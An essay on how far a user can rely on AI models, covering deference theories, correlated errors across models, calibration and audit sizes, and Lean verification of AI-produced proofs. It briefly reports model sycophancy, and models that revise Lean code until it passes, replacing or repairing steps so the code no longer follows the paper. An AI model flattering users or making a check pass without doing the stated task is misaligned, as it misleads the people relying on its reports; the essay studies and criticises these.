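Ines's opinion becomes more useful if she has time to check some of the model's answers, say by writing a full proof. The model gets 10 of the 100 series wrong, and 7 of those errors are among the 34 disagreements. If she checks only the disagreements, and her checks are sound, she catches 70 percent of the model's errors with about a third of the work of checking every answer, and finishes with 97 correct answers. Checking 34 series at random would catch 3 or 4 errors.

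Ines's disagreement with the model is a useful prompt to check its answer only if the model is less likely to be right when she disagrees. In the case where her opinion added nothing, checking the 25 disagreements would catch 2.5 of the 10 errors on average, the same as checking 25 series at random. But if the model is less likely to be right when she disagrees, her opinion is evidence about the answer, and under preemption she should ignore it. This is a problem for a defender of preemption who says that Ines could defer fully to the model in what she believes and still use her disagreement to guide her inquiry.

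The benefit also depends on her skill. If her accuracy falls to 50 percent, she and the model disagree about 50 series, which contain 5 of its 10 errors, so this way of choosing is no better than chance. At lower accuracy, it is worse than chance. The case for preemption is good when her skill is this low. Worsnip thinks the strictest kind of deference suits people who are outright incompetent to assess the evidence, such as an untrained person examining raw climate data.

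Ines could easily miss a fall in her own accuracy from 70 to 50 percent, because she would still get 90 answers right before checking by siding with the model. But her disagreements with it would no longer help her find its errors. If instead the model were right 99 percent of the time and Ines still 70 percent, checking the disagreements would still catch 70 percent of its errors, but she would need about 43 checks to catch one, compared with about 5 before.

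A group has more to lose than Ines does if everyone defers to the model. Suppose that she and two colleagues, each right 70 percent of the time, work separately and all conclude that a series diverges, but the model's answer is that it converges. If all four make errors independently, the three people are right about 59 percent of the time in such cases, even though each of them alone should have sided with the model. Worsnip makes the general point that a majority is more reliable than its members only if they don't simply defer to one another. If the three had asked the model first and adopted its answer, nobody would have known there was a disagreement to discuss.

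All of this assumes that Ines's errors are independent of the model's, and they may not be. In the worst case, she is wrong about every series that the model gets wrong. They then disagree about 20 series, and the model is right about all of them. Its 10 errors are among the 80 agreements, so checking the disagreements would catch none of them. Something like this could happen if she learned the subject from the model or read its answers before writing down her own. Using a second model in her place carries the same risk, since models can share errors too.

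The figures also change when a question has more than two possible answers. With ten options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other nine, two wrong answers will rarely match. When Ines and the model agreed, they would be right 99.5 percent of the time, and checking their disagreements, about 37 in all, would catch 97 percent of the model's errors. Even a user who was right only 30 percent of the time would help, because guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. But siding with the model in a disagreement is less safe than with two options, since both answers may be wrong. Wrong answers also tend to cluster around tempting mistakes, which makes shared errors more likely than these figures assume.

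Much of what a model contributes to joint theorizing doesn't fit this picture. When the model produces a ten-page proof or a new way to frame a problem, Ines usually has no answer of her own to compare with it.

### If only truth matters

Even Zagzebski wants people to judge conscientiously that an authority is more likely to be right than they are. Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, requires less of them. He imagines Ted, who learns a great deal from online sources, knows nothing about their credentials, and would believe them whether what they told him was true or false. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that nothing is wrong with Ted's blind trust *as such*, assuming that what matters about beliefs is having true ones and avoiding false ones.

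He uses "as such" to mean that nobody has to change Ted's habit to solve the problems it may cause. A computer with a crashed hard drive won't start until someone replaces the drive, but a cook who keeps burning the food can turn down the heat or stir more often. Unreliable sources are like the burnt food because there is more than one remedy. Someone could teach Ted to spot falsehoods or give him better sources. Giving him better sources is often easier, since experiments have found that people barely beat chance at telling when someone is lying. Schools already do this when they vet teachers and textbooks so that pupils can simply believe what they are taught.

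Ted might be trusting good sources only by luck. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that Ted's sources should also be reliable in similar circumstances, just as a good school makes sure that its substitute teachers are competent. He also doesn't think it makes sense to blame Ted for not investigating his sources. If Ted investigated them well, he would learn that they were reliable and keep trusting them, but if he did so badly, he might give them up for worse ones.

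The argument is sound within its limits, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to trust a model. It stipulates that the sources are reliable, which is what Ines needs to find out. It also leaves whoever maintains the sources with a lot of work to keep them reliable. For a user like Ted to be safe, the next version of a model would have to be as reliable as this one on whatever subject he asks about.

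Ines gets 90 answers right by trusting blindly and 97 by checking the disagreements, so blind trust isn't her most accurate policy. Ahlstrom-Vij can accept this, because he claims only that blind trust is no problem in itself, and she might learn more truths by spending the time on something other than checking. He also suggests that if autonomy means depending on others appropriately, Ted may have plenty of it. But Ted would believe a falsehood from his sources as readily as a truth, and he conducts no inquiry of his own. Someone like Ted could therefore be right almost all the time and still have very little epistemic agency.

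### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends this debate to AI systems. He thinks some could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are reliably better than their users in some domain. *AI Preemptionism* is the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Part of the view's appeal is that a specialized system doesn't get tired or have career interests.

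Lange rejects this view. He thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI, mainly because people can't see how a system reached its output. Human experts overlook things too, but users who know only that a system has an excellent record may assume it has already taken what they know into account. People in a misguided community can sometimes notice their authorities hesitating or contradicting themselves, but a machine may give no such signs. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with an opaque system's output also gives up her medical reasoning without getting any other reasoning to replace it.

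The first of these worries applies to language models at least as much as to the diagnostic systems Lange often has in mind, because a fluent answer can easily seem to cover everything. The last worry applies less, because Ines can ask a language model for a proof and check it herself, as she could with the lemma about bounded functions.

Lange proposes what he calls a total evidence view, on which the output is one reason among the user's others. He then turns it into a rule. The user defers unless at least one of four conditions holds:

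- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

If any of them holds, the user withholds deference or reconsiders it.

This rule is much closer to preemption than its name suggests. Grundmann, who calls his own view preemption, also says that an expert's verdict stops replacing a layperson's reasons if she has grounds to think that the expert lacks some of her evidence or is judging outside the field. He also lets her consider what other experts believe. Unlike Lange, he adds that the verdict replaces her reasons only if there is no reason to think that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. On both views, the user's own reasons ordinarily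 have no effect on what she ends up believing.

Ines's series shows how Lange's rule differs from a real total evidence view. Her reason, that the terms shrink toward zero, is discussed in every textbook, so she can't claim that the model's answer overlooked it. If none of the other conditions holds, she should defer under Lange's rule. On a total evidence view, she should also side with the model, but with 79 percent confidence instead of 90, and she should put this series on her list to check. The rule only covers whether to defer, so it can't reflect that difference. It therefore amounts to conditional preemption, even though Lange's definition describes a total evidence view.

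Lange could reply that the user still uses her reasons to watch for the four conditions, and he does say that she may put a neglected reason to the system or weigh it herself. But Grundmann's layperson can watch for exceptions too. Other philosophers have also tried to soften preemption with qualifications, and Hauswald (2021), in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism*, objects that some of their views can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule can explain this when one of his conditions holds, but not when a user has simply thought about a familiar reason and still finds it convincing.

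It is still a good rule of thumb because it is easy to apply and, on yes-or-no questions, will usually lead to the same answer as careful weighing. It would improve if users also wrote down their own answers first and treated disagreement as a reason to check.

Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. He was writing when AI still had trouble with competition-level mathematics, as he mentions in a footnote. Accuracy is no longer the main obstacle in that kind of mathematics, but he also requires ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when a condition for withholding deference is met. The requirement of a validated domain is even harder to meet in research, because a model's record on textbook series shows little about how it will do on a question nobody has answered. The rule may therefore require Ines to withhold deference where she most wants help,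 without specifying how much weight to give the model's answer instead.

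## How a user can judge a model's reliability

The figures for Ines's 100 series depend on her knowing how often the model was right, which she learned by trying it on exercises with an answer key. Most questions people bring to a model have no answer key, and someone who needs help with a question will have trouble checking the answer.

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own that she would trust. Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the experts' reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that one of them is better informed. He lists five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or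 bias, and track records. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, reports that Hauswald calls the AI version of this difficulty, in which two models give a user different answers, the "user/2-AI problem". Goldman's list is just as useful to someone deciding whether to believe a single model.

### Arguments, appraisals and interests

A novice who can't judge the steps of an argument can still watch how experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, Goldman takes this as some sign that the first knows more. He puts less weight on quick and smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. Grundmann, in the chapter *Experts*, distrusts the whole method because a quack may debate as well as a real expert, or better.

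Judging a speaker by how fluently they answer objections is even less reliable with models. A person usually needs years of study to answer objections fluently, so their fluency is some evidence that they know the subject. A model can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds, whether or not the objection is sound. Ines could ask a model to defend "converges" and then "diverges" and get a fluent paragraph each time, so an argument helps her only if she can follow it herself.

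Third-party appraisals of people are mostly degrees, licences and jobs. The nearest equivalent for models is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A mathematics degree is evidence about problems that weren't on the exam, because people who can pass the exam can usually do similar problems. The same inference is weaker for a model, because its training text may have included the test questions and its score may depend on how the test presents them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models on graduate-level science questions without the usual list of options, which research questions also lack. For 12.7 percent of the questions, no model gave the right answer. This happened less often when the models could choose from a list, partly because at least one of many models choosing from a few options will often guess correctly.

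People sometimes use one model to judge another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models' answers against those of another model. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. It made stronger models look less accurate, because their correct answers counted as wrong whenever the grading model was wrong.

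Goldman advises preferring experts who have no interest that could bias them. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Developers of commercial models all profit when users are satisfied, which gives them a reason to tolerate sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Because they share this interest, Goldman's advice gives Ines no reason to choose one commercial model over another. She can still discount a model's praise and give a developer's own test results less weight than an outsider's.

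### When a second model's agreement adds evidence

A user who doubts a model's answer can ask another model, but Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement may add no evidence, however reliable that expert is. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but anyone who already knows his opinion learns nothing more by polling them.

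Suppose Model A gives the answer H, and Model B gives H too. Goldman derives a condition from Bayes' rule. B's agreement is further evidence for H only if B is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false:

Pr(B gives H | A gives H, and H is true) > Pr(B gives H | A gives H, and H is false).

A source can fail this test even if it does not always agree. If B would agree with A 80 percent of the time whether A was right or wrong, its agreement would be no evidence that A was right. The higher the ratio of B's chance of agreeing when A is right to its chance of agreeing when A is wrong, the stronger the evidence.

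Suppose models A and B each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where B repeats 60 percent of A's errors.

| | Independent errors | B repeats 60% of A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 81 | 86 |
| **Only A right** | 9 | 4 |
| **Only B right** | 9 | 4 |
| **Both wrong** | 1 | 6 |
| **Right when they agree** | 81 of 82 (98.8%) | 86 of 92 (93.5%) |

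After seeing A's answer, Ines should be 90 percent confident in it. If the models' errors are independent, B's agreement removes almost nine-tenths of her remaining doubt. If B repeats 60 percent of A's errors, the models agree more often, but B's agreement removes only about a third of her doubt. Comparing their answers would also expose only 4 of A's 10 errors, instead of 9.

Goldman doubts that novices are entitled to assume that experts' opinions are independent. Even experts who have never influenced each other have often learned from the same third person. Similarly, rival companies train their models on much of the same text. A user can make the models' answers even less independent by pasting one model's answer into the question for another. Marinov therefore recommends getting each model's first assessment without showing it the other's response or the user's own hypothesis.

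### How often models err together

The figure of 60 percent is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs for which the researchers had reference answers. The three models come from different companies, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no tendency to err together and 1 would mean that they always erred on the same pairs. If two models both have error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

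p + ρ(1 − p).

With *p* at 8 percent and *ρ* at 0.56, this comes to about 60 percent.

Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as a correlated panel. For *n* judges the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), or 1.4 for these three models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same idea to a panel of nine and gets 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

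Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong about an item, accurate models will all seem to get it wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10 percent of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on ten judgments from weaker models, which made many errors of their own. For models that err on only 8 percent of items, a few bad labels could matter much more.

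Other studies suggest that bad labels are only part of the explanation, because models also tend to choose the same wrong option. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but a user without the answer key has no obvious way to tell which one.

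Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of them, more than twice the 2.3 percent expected from the correlations between pairs. That 5.2 percent is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

Choosing models from different families may help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with publicly available weights, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.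 This share depends largely on how often each model errs on its own, so Ines may gain more from a more accurate second model than from one in a different family.

However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini (0.12) in how far their responses deviated on 62 tasks, although a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Independence probably varies a good deal with the task and the pair of models, so a user can't safely apply a figure from one subject to another.

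A second model can still be a useful critic. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, gives promising arguments to two or three other models and asks them to find errors. Idrissi doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation, but finds that their objections often save time. An objection, unlike a vote, identifies a particular step that a reader can examine.

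### Track records, and whether novices can judge them

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. He argues that a novice can check an expert's past answers without being an expert herself, because a question can be beyond her at one time and easy for her later. Ordinary people can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

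Grundmann accepts this for fields that make predictions but says mathematics and philosophy are not among them. That is too strict about mathematics, where an answer is often much easier to check than to find. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, Ines can check them by multiplying. But he is right about much other theorizing, because no later event will show Ines that she adopted the best definition or that a different framing would have led her further.

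Track records also go out of date faster for models than for people. Someone who sees the same doctor for ten years is relying on one person, who changes slowly. A developer may replace a model within months, and the old model's record is then only indirect evidence about the new one.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects more generally that applying any of Goldman's criteria properly already takes expertise. For instance, to discount a consensus because the experts depend on each other too much, a novice would have to know how much dependence is normal in the field. Biologists rightly take a lot of evolutionary theory on trust, and the right amount of deference varies by subject. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment on a field that isn't theirs. Levy argues that novices who use Goldman's criteria to settle a dispute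 are doing much the same, and are at least as unreliable.

He thinks the criteria help people extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its professors. But someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions can apply the same criteria just as carefully and end up trusting the wrong people.

Levy has in mind disputes like the one over climate change, in which skilled people contest the record, some of them dishonestly. Nobody disputes that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but his objection still applies to part of what Ines does. She can't inspect two models' training to see whether their errors are independent, so she has to trust the people who measured it. When she checks a model against an answer key, her trust in the model depends on her trust in the textbook. The check is worth doing if the textbook is good, because it could also have shown that the model was bad.

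The objection is strongest where neither an answer key nor a later event shows whether the model was right. Levy points out that a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, Ines may be able to confirm that a proof works with the model's new definition, but not whether she needed one.

### Scoring stated confidence

When Ines can check the model's answers, she can also test whether its stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy. For example, about 80 percent of the claims the model states with 80 percent confidence should be true.

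A common measure is the Brier score. For each claim, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Square the differences and average them. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Suppose a model states ten claims at 90 percent and seven are true. Its score is

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25.

If the model had stated all ten claims at 70 percent confidence, its score would have been 0.21. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, and the three false claims account for nearly all of the 0.25. By this measure, the model's confidence was no better than answering "50 percent" every time, which would also score 0.25.

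If the model stated all ten claims at 70 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated here, but Ines wouldn't know which claims to check. If it instead stated five claims at 100 percent, all of them true, and the other five at 40 percent, two of them true, it would also be calibrated and would score 0.12. Ines could then find every error by checking only the five claims at 40 percent. Calibration alone is therefore a low standard, since anyone who knows their overall accuracy can meet it by repeating that number.

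Ten claims are too few to show that a model is overconfident. Even if 90 percent of the claims it makes with 90 percent confidence are true, a sample of ten such claims would contain seven or fewer true ones about 7 percent of the time.

### How many answers to check

Small samples are even more misleading when errors are rare. If Ines checks 30 of a model's answers at random and finds no errors, she can rule out only error rates above about 9.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A model with an error rate of 10 percent would pass all 30 checks with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. As a rule of thumb, *n* checks without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*, so she would need about 300 error-free checks to show that the model errs less than 1 percent of the time.

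The sample also has to be random and drawn from the kind of question Ines wants to rely on the model for. She will be tempted to check the answers that are easiest to check. If the model makes most of its errors on hard questions, she will then overestimate its reliability.

Ines can catch some errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Ines could ask in separate conversations whether a series converges and whether it diverges. In experiments on pairs of models, such contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. The test can't reveal an error when the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so passing it is much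 weaker evidence of reliability than good results on a random sample of marked answers.

How soon people start to defer also matters. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round, updates imperfectly on the result, and can see everyone's full record of past predictions. When the scientists also move toward the average opinion of those with the best records, the community is less accurate than when they form their beliefs alone. In the early rounds, some scientists have good records by luck, and the others adopt their opinions. Once everyone believes nearly the same thing, the records no longer show who is more reliable. Accuracy improves greatly when the scientists wait until round 51 before using anyone's testimony.

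The analogy with models is imperfect, because a model far better than its users doesn't need luck to have the best record. But a research group can make the same mistake if its members adopt a model after one impressive week and start getting their answers from it. They then lose the independent opinions they could have compared it with.

### Whether users trust the right answers

Users may not recognize how confident a model is, even when its confidence is well calibrated. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) studies two forms of this problem. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people can tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones and how well the model's confidence separates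 them.

Experiments by Steyvers and his colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate models' answers are, according to UC Irvine (2025), his employer. Steyvers says that explanations can be adjusted to help users better gauge a model's uncertainty and tell correct answers from incorrect ones. So some of users' overconfidence comes from how a model presents its answers, and a user can't assume that a confident explanation reflects high confidence inside the model. Models have changed a great deal since these experiments, so how much people overestimated accuracy then is a poor guide to how much they do now.

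Other researchers study what people do with advice. They call reliance "appropriate" if people can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly, a definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses in reviewing how to measure it. In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the system's advice, and then answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows Schemmer and colleagues in using two measures:

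- relative AI reliance: when the participant was wrong and the advice was right, how often she switched;
- relative self-reliance: when the participant was right and the advice was wrong, how often she kept her answer.

In Ines's original 100 series, she was wrong and the model right about 27, and she was right and the model wrong about 7. If she always sides with the model, she scores 100 percent on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and the scores are reversed if she never does. To score 100 percent on both, she has to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, for instance by proving the answer each time.

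These measures can make a worse policy look better. Suppose Ines goes by her feeling about each series, and switches in 21 of the 27 cases and holds firm in 4 of the 7. Her scores of 78 and 57 percent look more balanced than the 100 and 0 she would get by always siding with the model, but she ends up with 88 correct answers instead of 90. The measures don't reflect how many cases of each kind there are, so researchers should report final accuracy as well.

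*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also checks how well people judge themselves, by comparing how many answers they think they got right with how many they actually did. It argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on a model appropriately. Ines can check herself the same way with any exercises that have an answer key.

All of these measures are harder to apply to joint theorizing. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), most earlier studies used systems that predict a single label, so participants either accepted or rejected the advice. But with a long proof, Ines may accept four of its lemmas, repair one, and take an idea from the rest.

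### Forecasting, where events mark the answers

Forecasting comes closest to the conditions Goldman wanted. Once the forecast date has passed, someone who knows nothing about the subject can usually see who was right. A model forecasting future events also can't draw on answers in its training text.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best automated ones. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Anyone who had carefully measured the models' reliability in spring 2025 and still relied on that measurement a year later would have trusted the models far too little.

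Good forecasts can still have correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation was about the same without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Part of this correlation is shared bad luck. If three forecasters all reasonably give a candidate a 30 percent chance and she wins, all three are off by 70 points. But people who forecast the same events share that luck too, and their errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Asking all three models was therefore only a little more informative than asking one.

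### Why checking has to continue

Idrissi thinks that if reliable evidence showed that a model makes fewer mistakes than people at some kind of mathematics, mathematicians should change their practices to reflect it. But Idrissi asks how they would know that the model was still reliable if they stopped checking. It might do worse after an update, on a different subject, or if people started choosing their problems in a new way. On this view, independent audits serve both to find errors in particular arguments and to maintain the evidence that makes trust reasonable. Idrissi applies the same standard to human mathematicians, whose past reputation doesn't exempt them from scrutiny.

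Checks that find no errors in a very reliable model are still worthwhile, because they justify a user's continued trust in the answers she hasn't checked. If the model errs once in 100 answers, she will have to check 100 on average to find one error, and most of her checks will seem pointless. She doesn't have to do all the checks herself, as long as someone independent of the developer does them and she has reason to trust that person's reports.

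The audits also have to be large enough to detect a change. If an update raised the error rate from 1 percent to 5 percent, a fresh sample of 30 answers would contain no errors about one time in five. A sample of 60 would contain none about one time in twenty.

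## Checking the argument instead of trusting the source

When a model gives Ines an argument, she can check the steps instead of relying on its record. Long arguments need this even when the source is very good. Suppose a model produces an argument of 20 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

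0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If a model gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, nearly one 20-step argument in five has a flaw somewhere. With 100 steps, nearly two in three do. For 99 percent of 20-step arguments to be sound, the model would have to get 99.95 percent of its steps right.

Ines can close most of this gap by checking each step. If she catches nine out of ten bad steps and someone repairs them correctly, only one step in a thousand is still wrong, and the argument is sound 98 percent of the time. She needs to be able to recognize a bad step most of the time, but she doesn't need to be able to find the argument herself.

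Checking an argument takes less work than producing it when most of the work went into searching. Whoever finds a proof usually tries many ideas that fail, and the reader has to follow only the one that worked. But models have made the search much easier, and people read no faster than before, so a proof that costs a few dollars to generate may take an expert days to check. One remedy is to have a program do the checking.

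### How a program checks a proof

Formal verification starts from an informal claim, such as Ines's lemma that her continuous function f stays within some bound. A person or a model first translates the claim into a statement in an unambiguous formal language. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose library, Mathlib, already defines terms such as "continuous". The next step is to write a proof in the same language. Finally, a small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of how the proof was produced.

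But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what Ines meant. She wants to know that there is one number B such that |f(x)| ≤ B for every x. A careless translation might reverse the order of the quantifiers, so that for every x there is some B with |f(x)| ≤ B. That is true of any function, because B can be |f(x)|. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and Ines would have a verified theorem that doesn't show that f is bounded.

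Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, has a similar example. It gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3). But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

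An expert can spot that slip at a glance, but some statements depend on very long definitions. According to Xena, one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was the fact that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is evidence, since many mistakes would have made the statement false and impossible to prove, as with Fermat. But it doesn't protect against mistakes that make a statement easier to prove, like the one in Ines's lemma.

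The code may also prove a different result from the one the reader cares about. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems, many of them with Lean code. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena counts about 38 theorems, out of 290 with Lean code, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

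Despite these limits, a reliable checker makes even an unreliable model useful. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, a May 2026 study, an agent that wrote its proofs in Lean solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Because Lean checked the proofs, nobody had to read hundreds of failed ones to find the nine that worked.

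Formalizing a proof used to take so much work that few people did it. The length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, called the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), can be very large. Models now do much of this writing. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes a project to formalize proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. With help from an AI system, the team finished the 8-dimensional case in five days and the 24-dimensional one, over 200,000 lines of code, in two weeks. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

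### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The largest test of this approach so far came on November 20, 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. If each theorem or lemma independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be only about 44 percent. So even an extraordinary track record by the author or the model would not have justified confidence in the proof.

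*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the archive, shows that two files contain all the claims to be proved and the other 175,185 supply the proof. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced it, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit this proof.

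The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified the proof on four grounds:

- experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined the statement in Mathlib;
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file of raw proof steps;
- two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib;
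- several kernels, some of them by outside programmers and in different languages, had accepted the proof.

Using several kernels matters because Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Two of the programs that accepted this proof come with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The axioms also need checking, since anyone can prove anything by assuming it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This overlap would be a concern if his were the only checks, but many other people got matching results.

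Most mathematicians haven't run any of this themselves and believe the result because others report having done so. They are still in the position of Hardwig's layperson, but what they take on trust is much easier to test. They no longer need to trust Alpöge or Claude, only that a computation came out as reported, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat it. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, however, the blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide access to one with 96 processor cores.

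The check also did not explain *why* the hypothesis is true. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument, so the proof did not yet meet the mathematician Terence Tao's demand that authors be able to explain their proofs.

### When the program checks a different argument

Alpöge released code but no written proof to compare it with. OpenAI released both a paper and Lean code for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the theorem, a solution can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the code does not always follow OpenAI's paper.

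They illustrate the problem with a school-level example. It is true that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the proof they supplied wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked a model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was fine.

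In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper gives an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, and the code proves a different estimate by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that anything in the paper is wrong. But anyone who uses the paper's lemma in new work is relying on a version that the corresponding code does not prove.

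They trace the mismatches to how such translation works. A model drafts Lean code using the written proof as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean never checks whether the code still follows the paper, so a model can pass by repairing a bad step or replacing a good one.

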